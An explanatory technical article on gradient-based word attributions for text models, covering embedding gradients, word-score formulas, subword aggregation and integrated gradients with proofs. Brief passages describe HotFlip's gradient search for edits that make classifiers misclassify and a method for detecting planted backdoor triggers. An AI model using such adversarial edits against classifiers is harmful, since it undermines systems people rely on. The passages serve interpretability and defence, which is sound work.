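# Attributing a Text Model's Predictions to Words Through Word Embeddings

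## How text enters a neural network and where gradients can reach it

Text classifiers and language models make predictions from text, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a comment is abusive, or which word comes next. An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to a prediction, and for text the parts people care about are the words. Many attribution methods use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. The output has no derivative with respect to a word, because words don't vary continuously and there is nothing halfway between "hate" and "love". However, a neural network first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of real numbers called its embedding, and the output can be differentiated with respect to those numbers. Gradient methods for text therefore score the numbers in the embeddings,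 then use those scores to compute scores for the words.

### From characters to a prediction

*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson in the software company Hugging Face's course on language models, runs the sentence "I hate this so much!" through DistilBERT, a small network trained here to label sentences as positive or negative. A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of text in the model's vocabulary. In this case, the tokens are the five words and the exclamation mark. It then looks up each token's number: 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999. It also adds a marker at the front (101) and another at the end (102), so the model receives eight numbers.

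Tokens need not be words. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) give an example sentence that has 36 tokens if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. Character tokens produce very long sequences, while word tokens require a huge vocabulary and leave the model unable to handle words outside it. Current practice is a compromise that gives common words their own tokens and splits rarer ones into pieces. Stanford University's *hf transformers tutorial* shows "Hugging" split into "Hu" and "gging". A word may therefore have several embeddings, and its score has to account for all of them.

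Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so token 4,012 is not "a little more" than token 4,011. In teaching material from Northeastern University, the text "hello hello" becomes 14990 and 23811, because that tokenizer counts a leading space as part of the token. Renumbering the whole vocabulary at random and reordering the model's tables to match would give exactly the same model. Any slope drawn through the token numbers would change completely, so it cannot measure anything about the text.

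The network replaces each token with its row of the embedding matrix E, which has one row per vocabulary token and d columns. In DistilBERT, E has about 30,000 rows and d is 768, with all values learned during training. Eight tokens become 8 × 768 = 6,144 real numbers. Later layers combine the rows through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The last layer produces two numbers, 4.1692 for "negative" and −3.3464 for "positive", which correspond to probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005.

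### The lookup as a matrix product

Picking a row out of a table is not a differentiable operation. It does have an exact equivalent that is, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out. Write a token as a one-hot vector o, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, a 1 in the place of the token at hand and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying o by E returns exactly the row that the lookup would have returned. Stack the n one-hot vectors of a text into a matrix X, and the whole model is

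output = F(XE).

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses this form. X represents the text as zeros and ones, and XE contains the embeddings as n × d real numbers. F is everything after the embedding lookup. It is differentiable almost everywhere, which is enough for computing gradients.

F also accepts vectors that don't correspond to any word. The rows of E are about 30,000 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and F produces an output for any point between them. Gradient methods depend on this, and many of their problems come from it. For example, the all-zero vector is often used to represent "no word". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) recommend it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, but acknowledge that it is not a valid input to a text network.

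### What one backward pass gives

The gradient of F at a given input is the list of its partial derivatives. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes and the others stay fixed. Since F takes n × d numbers, its gradient has n × d entries, and each token has a row g of d entries. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the gradient to the coefficients of a linear model, which people routinely multiply by the input values to see what each input contributed.

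A single backward pass gives the gradient for all 6,144 numbers, so there is no need to nudge them one at a time. A network is a long composition of simple functions with known derivatives, and the chain rule gives the derivative of a composition as a product of the derivatives along it. The backward pass computes this product starting from the output. It finds how the output depends on the last layer's values, uses that to find how it depends on the layer before, and continues down to the embeddings. All tokens share the work done in the upper layers, so their gradients are computed together. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score every token of a long mathematical solution under a model that grades reasoning steps. The gradient estimate takes one forward and one backward pass for all the tokens, while blanking them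 out one by one would take a separate run of the grader for each.

The chain rule can go one step further back, through the lookup. Coordinate j of an embedding is xⱼ = Σᵥ oᵥEᵥⱼ, summing over the vocabulary, so its derivative with respect to oᵥ is just the table entry Eᵥⱼ. Hence

∂F/∂oᵥ = Σⱼ Eᵥⱼgⱼ, or, for all v at once, gradient at o = Eg.

The result has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, including all those that do not occur in the text. Each entry is the dot product of that token's embedding with g. Replacing one token by another takes away the 1 at the old token's place and puts a 1 at the new one's. If a is the old embedding and b the new one, the first-order estimate of the change in output is therefore

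(b − a) · g.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to find small edits that make a text classifier misclassify its input. The eight-token sentence above has roughly 240,000 possible single-token swaps, and one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix product estimate the effects of them all.

By the identity above, one-hot gradients and embedding gradients give the same estimate for the same swap, though the literature sometimes lists them as different techniques. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does so when sorting earlier search methods. Methods that use these gradients can still differ in which swaps they then try.

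### Why a whole word is a large step

A first-order estimate follows the tangent to F at the current input, so its error depends on how far the input moves and how sharply F curves along the way. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) doesn't use gradients but faces the same problem, and replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space as the closest available substitute for a small change.

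In an invented example with d = 2, let the score for "negative" be F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂ and let "hate" have the embedding (2, −1). Then F = 5 and the gradient is g = (4, −1).

| Replace "hate" by | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dislike" | (1.5, −1) | −2 | −1.75 |
| "love" | (−1, 2) | −15 | −6 |
| "loathe" | (−3, −1) | −20 | +5 |

The estimate is about right for the nearby swap. For "love" it has the right sign but is badly off in size, and for "loathe" even the sign is wrong. F can also be flat in places. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimated change from moving x back to 0 is zero, although the output would drop by 1.

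Results are mixed on how often real models behave like this. In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a search over single-character swaps to fool a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the wrong answer needed 0.9 confidence to count. However, they recomputed the gradient after every edit, so each estimate had to hold for only one step.

On larger models, *GlitchMiner* searched for "glitch tokens", which a language model fails to repeat when asked. It used the first-order estimate to decide which tokens to test next. Across ten models, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens as it was allowed to consider more distant neighbours of the current token, and it did markedly worse with no limit on distance. Wu and colleagues attribute this to error in the first-order estimate. That is plausible, but they only counted glitch tokens and did not measure the error.

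Cardoso and colleagues edited prompts for the language model Gemma 2 2B to activate chosen internal features, and checked how the gradient had ranked the token swaps that helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly among the 1,024 top-ranked replacements, so a better rank within that group hardly made success more likely. However, the gains tended to be larger near the top, and over the whole vocabulary the better-ranked tokens contained more improvements. The ranking was therefore informative but very noisy, and it systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. This is why prompt-search methods tend to use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and then run the model on each candidate.

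*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for shrinking a token's vector towards zero instead of exchanging it for another token's. On eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with the model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the first-order estimate of the effect on the answer's log-likelihood was within about 10% in the median, though individual errors could be much larger. The vectors were inside the network and were altered at one layer at a time, and the measurement covered only the quarter of cases where removing the vector mattered most. Still, the result suggests that the gradient's poor record on swaps should not count against every use of it. Integrated gradients, for example, averages gradients along a line from a reference input to the text, which involves fading tokens rather than turning them into different words.

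### Position vectors, markers and masks

F receives position information as well as token embeddings. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the classic design adds to each token's embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Phuong and Hutter call the sum the token's initial embedding. Adding a constant does not affect a derivative, so g is the same whether one differentiates with respect to the token's own vector or the sum. But if a method multiplies g by the embedding or sets the embedding to zero, it matters whether "the embedding" includes the position vector.

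The markers at either end have embeddings and gradients like any other token, and they affect the model's output. Hugging Face's course runs the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." with and without them. The score for "positive" is 1.6123 with the markers and 2.8789 without them. An attribution method will usually give the markers a share of the credit, and someone has to decide how to handle that share.

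Software processes texts in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. An attention mask, a row of ones and zeros, marks which positions are real. Where the mask has a zero, the model sets the attention score to minus infinity before turning scores into weights, so the weight is exactly zero. In Hugging Face's *Handling multiple sequences*, a two-token input scores 0.5803 for the first label on its own, 1.3373 with one unmasked padding token added, and 0.5803 again once that token is masked. A masked padding token has no influence on the other positions, so a prediction read from those positions has zero gradient at the padding token. Language models that write from left to right mask later tokens in the same way, so the prediction made at one position has zero gradient at the tokens after it.

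### Which output to explain

The two numbers at the end of the DistilBERT example, 4.1692 and −3.3464, are logits, raw scores that can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The output to explain can be a logit or a probability, and the choice can change a word's attribution. For example, a word that raises both logits equally contributes to the "negative" logit but doesn't change the probability of "negative".

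With two classes, the probability p depends only on the difference between the logits, and its gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of that difference. For "I hate this so much!" the factor is about 0.00054 because the predicted probability is so close to 0 or 1. Every score based on the probability's gradient is therefore about 1,800 times smaller than one based on the gradient of the logit difference. Within one text, this doesn't change how the words rank, since the same factor applies to all of them. It can change the ranking when a method adds up gradients from several inputs, because the factor is different for each input. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give one reason to use probabilities, which is that they carry information about one class relative to the others. They knew of no earlier measurement of the difference between using probabilities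 and using logits, so they tested both.

For any chosen output, an attribution method measures contributions relative to a baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information. Faithfulness is how well the attributions reflect what the model relied on. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish faithfulness from whether people find an explanation useful.

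## From many coordinate scores to one score per word

For "I hate this so much!", one backward pass through DistilBERT gives 768 derivatives for each of the eight tokens. Scoring how much "hate" mattered requires combining its 768 derivatives into a single number. Researchers use several formulas for this, which measure different things and can rank the same words in opposite orders.

Let x be a token's embedding, with coordinates x₁ to x_d, and let g be the gradient of the output at that embedding. All the descriptions in the table are first-order.

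| Word score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/d) Σⱼ gⱼ | Effect of raising all coordinates together by the same amount |
| L1 norm | Σⱼ abs(gⱼ) | Largest effect when every coordinate may move by up to a fixed small amount |
| L2 norm, or gradient norm | √(Σⱼ gⱼ²) | Largest effect of a small step of fixed length in any direction |
| Dot product, or gradient times input | Σⱼ xⱼgⱼ | Contribution of the word relative to a zero vector |
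| Norm of the elementwise product | √(Σⱼ (xⱼgⱼ)²) | Largest effect of small percentage changes to the coordinates, when the squares of the percentages have a fixed sum |

### Sensitivity and contribution

The L2 norm of the gradient g measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in the embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. A small step δ changes the output by about g · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of g times the length of δ, with equality when δ points along g. So a step of length ε can change the output by at most about ε times the L2 norm. If each coordinate can instead move by up to ε, the largest change is about ε Σⱼ|gⱼ|, which is ε times the L1 norm. This happens when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative.

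The dot product x · g of a word's embedding x and the gradient g estimates how much the word contributes to the output. Replacing the embedding with the zero vector is a step of −x, so the estimated change in the output is −x · g. The dot product is therefore positive for a word that raises the output and negative for one that lowers it. It is also the word's own entry in Eg, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector.

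Suppose two words, A and B, both have the embedding (1, 1), but the gradient is (3, −3) at A and (1, 1) at B. The dot product of the embedding and gradient is 3 − 3 = 0 for A and 1 + 1 = 2 for B. The L2 norm of the gradient is √18 ≈ 4.24 for A and √2 ≈ 1.41 for B. A is therefore three times as important as B by gradient norm but contributes nothing by dot product.

Both results are correct. The output is steep at A only in the direction (1, −1), and it is flat along (1, 1), the direction of the line from A's embedding to zero. The norm is the right score for whether a small disturbance at A could change the prediction, and the dot product is the right score for how much of the prediction came from A. Neither score corresponds to an edit that a writer could make to the text.

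### Where the formulas came from

The dot product goes back at least to 2014. That June, in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) trained a network that builds a vector for each sentence of a film review. They scored each sentence by the dot product of its vector with the gradient at that vector. In December, in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) spelled out the version for words, deriving it as the derivative with respect to the word's one-hot entry. They used the absolute value, so their scores had no sign. They also differentiated an unusual quantity, the loss the network would incur if the true label were the opposite of its prediction.

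They tested the sentence scores by giving extracts to a separate, simpler classifier. It labelled 83.0% of reviews correctly when given the full text, 82.8% when given only the top-scoring fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% when given randomly chosen sentences. The dot product therefore found sentences relevant to the task. The test can't show that the original network relied on those sentences, because a different model classified the extracts. It also didn't compare the dot product with the gradient norm.

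The mean absolute gradient comes from Li, Chen and colleagues' *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015, usually cited as 2016). They mostly plotted the absolute derivative of each coordinate separately, but in one experiment, with a network that learned to repeat its input, they averaged these values over each 1,000-number word vector. This average is the L1 norm divided by d, so the two rank words identically.

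Li and colleagues also reported a case where the method gave misleading scores. A simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the large derivatives were all in the second clause. The researchers blamed the first-order approximation. Taking absolute values may also have contributed, because it hides whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. That could explain the high scores for "the plot is interesting", but not the low ones for "I hate the movie".

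Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the signed dot product was better founded than the mean absolute gradient, and compared the two on translation models. For each translated word, they found the highest-scoring source word and checked it against alignments marked by people. They also tried SmoothGrad, which averages scores over copies of the input with random noise in the embeddings. The error rates for German to English were as follows, with lower being better:

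| Model | Mean absolute gradient | Dot product | Mean absolute gradient, SmoothGrad | Dot product, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 39.0 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 27.3 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 41.0 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 51.1 | 77.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 |

With a single gradient, the dot product did better than the other formula on the convolutional model but much worse on the transformer. Averaging over noise improved the dot product's results on all three models and brought the two formulas level on the transformer. The dot product may be more sensitive to noise because it depends on the gradient's direction as well as its size. However, these figures measure agreement with human alignments, and a model may translate a word by relying on something other than its counterpart.

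Papers use names for these scores inconsistently. Liu and colleagues use "Input × Gradient" for the norm of the elementwise product, which is never negative, while Bastings and colleagues use the same name for the dot product. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the absolute value of the dot product. In *AdapLeR* (2022), gradient times input is a vector, which needs a mean or an L2 norm to become a score. The formula for the L2 norm in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) omits the square root, which changes the sizes of the scores but not their order.

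"Mean" is also ambiguous, so methods from different papers can be safely compared only by their formulas. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) applies the mean to whatever coordinate scores a method returns. If those scores are the products xⱼgⱼ, the mean is the dot product divided by d and ranks words identically. If they are the bare derivatives gⱼ, it is the mean in the first table, which leaves out the embedding. Bastings and colleagues found the mean of the derivatives far worse than either norm at locating rules they had planted in BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives.

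### What survives a change of coordinates

The coordinates of an embedding space are partly a matter of convention. Suppose we multiply every embedding by an invertible d × d matrix M and add a first layer to the network that multiplies by M⁻¹. The new network produces the same output as the old one for every text. If a word score measures something about how the model treats the text, it arguably should stay the same too.

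The new embedding is x′ = Mx. By the chain rule, the new gradient is g′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀg. Their dot product is

x′ · g′ = (Mx)ᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀg = xᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹g = x · g.

The dot product is therefore the same for every invertible M. For the L2 norm,

‖g′‖² = gᵀM⁻¹(M⁻¹)ᵀg = gᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹g.

This equals ‖g‖² for every g only when MᵀM is the identity matrix, that is, when M is a rotation or a reflection. Doubling every embedding halves every gradient norm, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same, but stretching some directions more than others can change it.

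The mean, the L1 norm and the norm of the elementwise product can change even when the coordinates are only rotated. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns word A's gradient (3, −3) into (4.24, 0), word B's gradient (1, 1) into (0, 1.41), and the embedding they share into (0, 1.41). Then stretching the first coordinate by a factor of six divides the first entry of each gradient by six.

| Word score | Original: A, B | Rotated: A, B | Rotated and stretched: A, B |
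|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0, 1 | 2.12, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.71 |
| L1 norm | 6, 2 | 4.24, 1.41 | 0.71, 1.41 |
| L2 norm | 4.24, 1.41 | 4.24, 1.41 | 0.71, 1.41 |
| Dot product | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Norm of the elementwise product | 4.24, 1.41 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The rotation alone reverses the rankings by the mean and by the norm of the elementwise product. The stretch reverses the rankings by the L1 and L2 norms. Neither change affects how the network handles the text.

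How serious this problem is depends on whether the coordinates of a trained network are arbitrary, and they may not be. Li and colleagues found that particular dimensions in their networks marked negation and quantification, which would be some reason to look at coordinates one at a time. But we would still need to choose a scale for each coordinate, and the norms depend on that choice.

The dot product has its own weakness because it depends on where zero is. If we add a fixed vector c to every embedding and have the next layer subtract it, the gradients don't change, so the mean and the L1 and L2 norms don't either. But the dot product becomes x · g + c · g. With c = (1, −1), A's score rises from 0 to 6 while B's stays at 2, and the ranking reverses again. Including position vectors in x shifts the score in a similar way.

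An explicit baseline b removes this dependence. The score (x − b) · g stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates and any shift, provided b is transformed in the same way as x. The choice of b replaces the arbitrary choice of zero, and it needs to be justified.

### Keeping the sign and the total

Adding up the products xⱼgⱼ over a word's coordinates gives the dot product of its embedding and gradient. Adding these dot products over all the tokens gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if every embedding shrank to zero. Grouping coordinates into tokens, tokens into words and words into sentences doesn't change this total. For integrated gradients the corresponding total is exact, a property known as completeness.

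Taking the norm of each word's coordinate scores loses the sign of its contribution and the total across words. Suppose the coordinate scores are (2, 1) for "good" and (−2, −1) for "not". The sums are +3 and −3, so the two words cancel. The L2 norms are both 2.24, so they don't show that one word opposes the other, and their total of 4.47 doesn't correspond to any change in the output. A better attribution method doesn't help if a norm is applied afterwards. Liu and colleagues also take the L2 norm of the coordinate scores from integrated gradients, so their word scores no longer add up to the change in output.

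Some applications need the sign of a word's score. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) examines a classifier of abusive comments that gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic. Liu and Avci used integrated gradients and summed the coordinate scores of each token. The average score of "gay" over the test comments was 0.272. They retrained the classifier with an added penalty, the squared difference between a word's score and a target. With a target of 0 for words that name social groups, the average score of "gay" fell to 0.000 and the probability for the sentence fell to 0.141.

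In a second experiment, they set the target to +1 for words known to be toxic. A norm would not have worked there, because a word can have a large norm even if it pushes the prediction towards "not toxic".

Other applications need only the size of a word's score. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, look for triggers, rare strings such as "cf" that an attacker has trained a classifier to react to. They expect a trigger to dominate the gradient, so they divide each token's L2 gradient norm by the average for the sentence. They combine the result with a score based on attention and flag sentences in which one token stands out. Dividing by the average makes it easier to compare sentences with gradients of different overall size, but the largest possible ratio equals the number of tokens, so one token can stand out further in a long sentence than in a short one.

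### From word pieces to words

A tokenizer may split a word, as with "Hu" and "gging", and each piece then has its own score. The usual ways to combine them are the sum, the mean and the maximum. Suppose "Face" is a single token with a score of 1.5, and consider two invented cases for "Hugging":

| Scores of "Hu" and "gging" | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +3 and −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

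In the first case, "Hugging" scores higher than "Face" under the sum but lower under the mean and the maximum. In the second, it scores higher only under the maximum, which discards the −2. The token scores, including the one for "Face", add up to 3.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, and only the sum gives word scores with the same totals. The mean divides a word's total by its number of pieces. The maximum keeps only one piece's score, so it preserves the total only if the discarded scores add up to zero.

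The sum tends to favour words with many pieces, which are usually rare words. The effect is clearest with norms, which are never negative, so an extra piece can't lower the sum. Signed scores can cancel, but a word with more pieces can still reach a larger total in either direction.

Whether this is a distortion depends on what the score is for. Removing a three-piece word removes three vectors, so the sum of the dot products is the right first-order estimate of its contribution. For sensitivity, the right rule depends on how the pieces may move. If each piece may move by ε, the largest change is ε times the sum of the L2 norms. If the pieces share one step of total length ε, it is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared norms. If only one piece may move, it is ε times the largest norm. For a word with four pieces of equal norm, these rules give 4, 2 and 1 times the norm of one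 piece, before multiplying by ε.

The same choice arises for longer stretches of text. *GBC* (2026) scores how strongly one language model's message affects another's output in a system of several cooperating models. It lists both the mean and the maximum over the message's tokens, for the L1 norm and for gradient times input. According to the paper, the maximum reduces noise from irrelevant tokens. That is sensible if a few words account for most of the message's effect, but a long message with many modest contributions would score low.

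Token scores are also hard to compare across models whose tokenizers split the same text differently. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem for 239 language models and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It computed gradient times input for every question token, with the log-probability of each answer option as the output. It then spread each token's score evenly over its characters and added up the character scores in each word, so every model had scores for the same list of words.

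Wang and colleagues add the score of each space to the word before it. This preserves the total but can move part of one word's score to another, because many tokenizers attach a space to the start of the following word. If a token consisting of a space and "cat" has a score of 4, each of its four characters receives 1, and the space's 1 goes to the word before "cat". For the one-letter word "a", half the score would move. This matters little for comparing whole models, which was their purpose, but it matters for reading the score of a short word.

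### Special markers and absolute shares

The markers at the start and end of a text have scores but don't belong to any word. A display can leave these scores out if the reader knows that the visible scores no longer add up to the total. Showing their sum as a separate item preserves the total. Spreading that sum over the words would also preserve it, but would credit the words with something they didn't contribute.

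Another option is to leave the markers unchanged in the baseline, as *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) does when applying integrated gradients to models that take both text and images. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between a token's vector and its baseline vector. For an unchanged marker that difference is zero, so its score is zero too. The markers still affect the output, but equally for the input and the baseline.

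Many displays then turn scores into percentages. Jiang and colleagues first sum the signed coordinate scores of each token, which keeps the total. They then divide each token's absolute score by the sum of all the tokens' absolute scores. They use these shares to study how much the model Qwen2.5-VL relies on an accompanying picture when it rates the concreteness of the word "nature" from 1 to 5. People rated the word 2.92 on average.

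| Picture | Share of image tokens | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.2% | 3 |
| Random noise | 4.5% | 3 |
| Photograph from ImageNet | 7.8% | 5 |
| Photograph from Wikimedia | 9.9% | 5 |

The image share rises together with the error, which fits their wider finding that photographs often push such ratings upwards. The shares are weaker evidence than they look, because they ignore the signs of the scores. A share of 9.9% could mean that the picture raised the output, lowered it, or did some of each with no net effect. If two text tokens score +5 each and two image tokens score +0.5 and −0.5, the image has a share of 9% and a net contribution of zero. An image can also take up many tokens, and their small scores of mixed sign add up when the signs are ignored. The output also changes between rows, because the method explains whichever rating the model predicts. The first two shares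 concern the logit for "3" and the last two the logit for "5". All the shares are for a single word, which Jiang and colleagues present as a case study.

Other ways to normalise have different drawbacks. Ding and colleagues set negative scores to zero before dividing for their pictures of word alignments. Suppose three words have scores of +4, −3 and +1, which total 2. Their absolute shares are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Setting the negative score to zero gives 80%, 0% and 20%, which hides the word that counted against the prediction. Dividing by the signed total gives 200%, −150% and 50%. These percentages keep the signs and add up to 100%, but they grow without limit as the total approaches zero. Absolute shares are easier to read and never exceed 100%, but the signed scores can't be recovered from them, so both should be shown together.

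## Integrated gradients on embeddings: definition, proof and a worked example

The word scores described so far use the gradient at a single point, the text itself. They fail when the output has levelled off, a problem researchers call saturation. In the earlier example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the gradient norm and gradient times input both give x a score of zero at x = 2, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

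Text classifiers saturate whenever they are confident. DistilBERT's probability for "I hate this so much!" is so close to 1 that small changes to the embeddings hardly affect it, even though the words produced that probability. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the text, including any part where the output is still rising.

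### The formula

Let x be the n × d array of embeddings for a text, where xᵢⱼ is coordinate j of token i, and let b be a baseline array of the same shape. The points b + t(x − b) form a straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the text (t = 1). The score of one coordinate is

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ(b + t(x − b)) dt.

The integral is the average slope along the line, so IG is the change in the coordinate times the average slope. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the output.

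A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IGᵢⱼ ≈ (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m.

With m = 1, the gradient is evaluated only at the text itself. If the baseline is also zero, the formula becomes xᵢⱼ times the gradient, and summing over a word's coordinates gives gradient times input. That score is therefore the coarsest approximation to IG that the formula can give.

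### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(t) = F(b + t(x − b)) be the output at each point on the line, so that h(0) = F(b) and h(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

h′(t) = Σᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ(b + t(x − b)).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0). Integrating the right side gives the sum of all the IG scores. Hence

Σᵢⱼ IGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(b).

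Summing the coordinate scores within each token, and then the token scores within each word, doesn't change this total. A token's score is the dot product of (xᵢ − bᵢ) with the average gradient at that token, so, like (x − b) · g, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

The proof needs a stronger condition on F along the line than the 2017 paper gave. Sundararajan and colleagues required F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase function meets this condition but violates the theorem. The function climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose slope is bounded and which have a derivative at almost every point of the line itself.

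That last requirement can fail in practice. Let F = max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Since x₁ and x₂ are equal at every point on the line, the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it, and IG is undefined. Software has to return some derivative at a tie. If it assigns a share w to x₁ and 1 − w to x₂, those shares become the scores. They still add up to 1, but the split is a programming convention. This could happen when the same word occurs twice in a text network that ignores word order and keeps the maximum over positions. An exact tie along a whole line is otherwise unlikely.

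### "great film"

Suppose a classifier uses word embeddings of dimension d = 2 and computes F = min(1, s), where s is the sum of all the embedding coordinates in the text. The word "great" has the embedding (1.5, 0.5) and "film" has (0.5, 0). The baseline is all zeros.

For "great film", s = 2.5 and F = 1. The output is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero in every coordinate, and every score based on it is zero for both words.

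Along the line from the baseline, s = 2.5t, which reaches 1 at t = 0.4. The derivative with respect to each coordinate is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so its average along the line is 0.4.

| Coordinate | Change from baseline | Average gradient | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great", first | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "great", second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "film", first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "film", second | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

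The word scores are 0.8 for "great" and 0.2 for "film". They add up to 1, which is F(x) − F(b).

The sum over m points gets there slowly, because the gradient drops suddenly at t = 0.4:

| Steps m | Share of points before the ceiling | "great" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 16 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.391 | 0.781 | 0.195 | 0.977 |
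| 256 | 0.398 | 0.797 | 0.199 | 0.996 |

In every row from four steps onwards, the score for "great" is four times the score for "film", but only because all the coordinates in this example stop affecting the output at the same point on the line. In a real network, different coordinates affect the output at different points, so too few steps can distort the ranking as well as the total.

### The axioms

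Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from general principles because they did not trust the available tests. In every experiment they could think of, a bad result might come from the attribution method, from the model, or from feeding the model altered inputs unlike anything in its training. They instead listed properties that an attribution method ought to have:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
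| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one coordinate and have different outputs, that coordinate has a non-zero score |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for all inputs have equal scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(b) |
| Linearity | The scores for αF + βG are α times the scores for F plus β times the scores for G |
| Dummy | A coordinate that never affects the output scores zero |
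| Symmetry | Two coordinates have equal scores if swapping them never changes F, and if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline |

Gradient times input violates sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid saturation but violate implementation invariance. Both work backwards through the network, as computing a gradient does, but DeepLIFT, for example, replaces derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold.

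The 2017 paper demonstrates this with the two formulas

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which are equal for every x₁ and x₂. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation score the two versions differently. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Along the line (3t, t) the output stays at zero until t = 0.5, so the average gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and the scores total 1, the output. Gradient times input gives 3 and −1, which total 2.

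Linearity is useful for models that write text, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The prompt's scores for the whole answer are therefore the sums of its scores for each generated token, as long as the baseline and the line are the same for every token. Someone who needs only the scores for the whole answer can compute them directly, without scoring each token separately.

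### How far the axioms single out IG

A path method replaces the straight line from the baseline to the input with another route. At each point on the route, it multiplies each partial derivative by the rate at which that coordinate is changing. The completeness proof works for any smooth route, so preferring the straight line requires a different justification.

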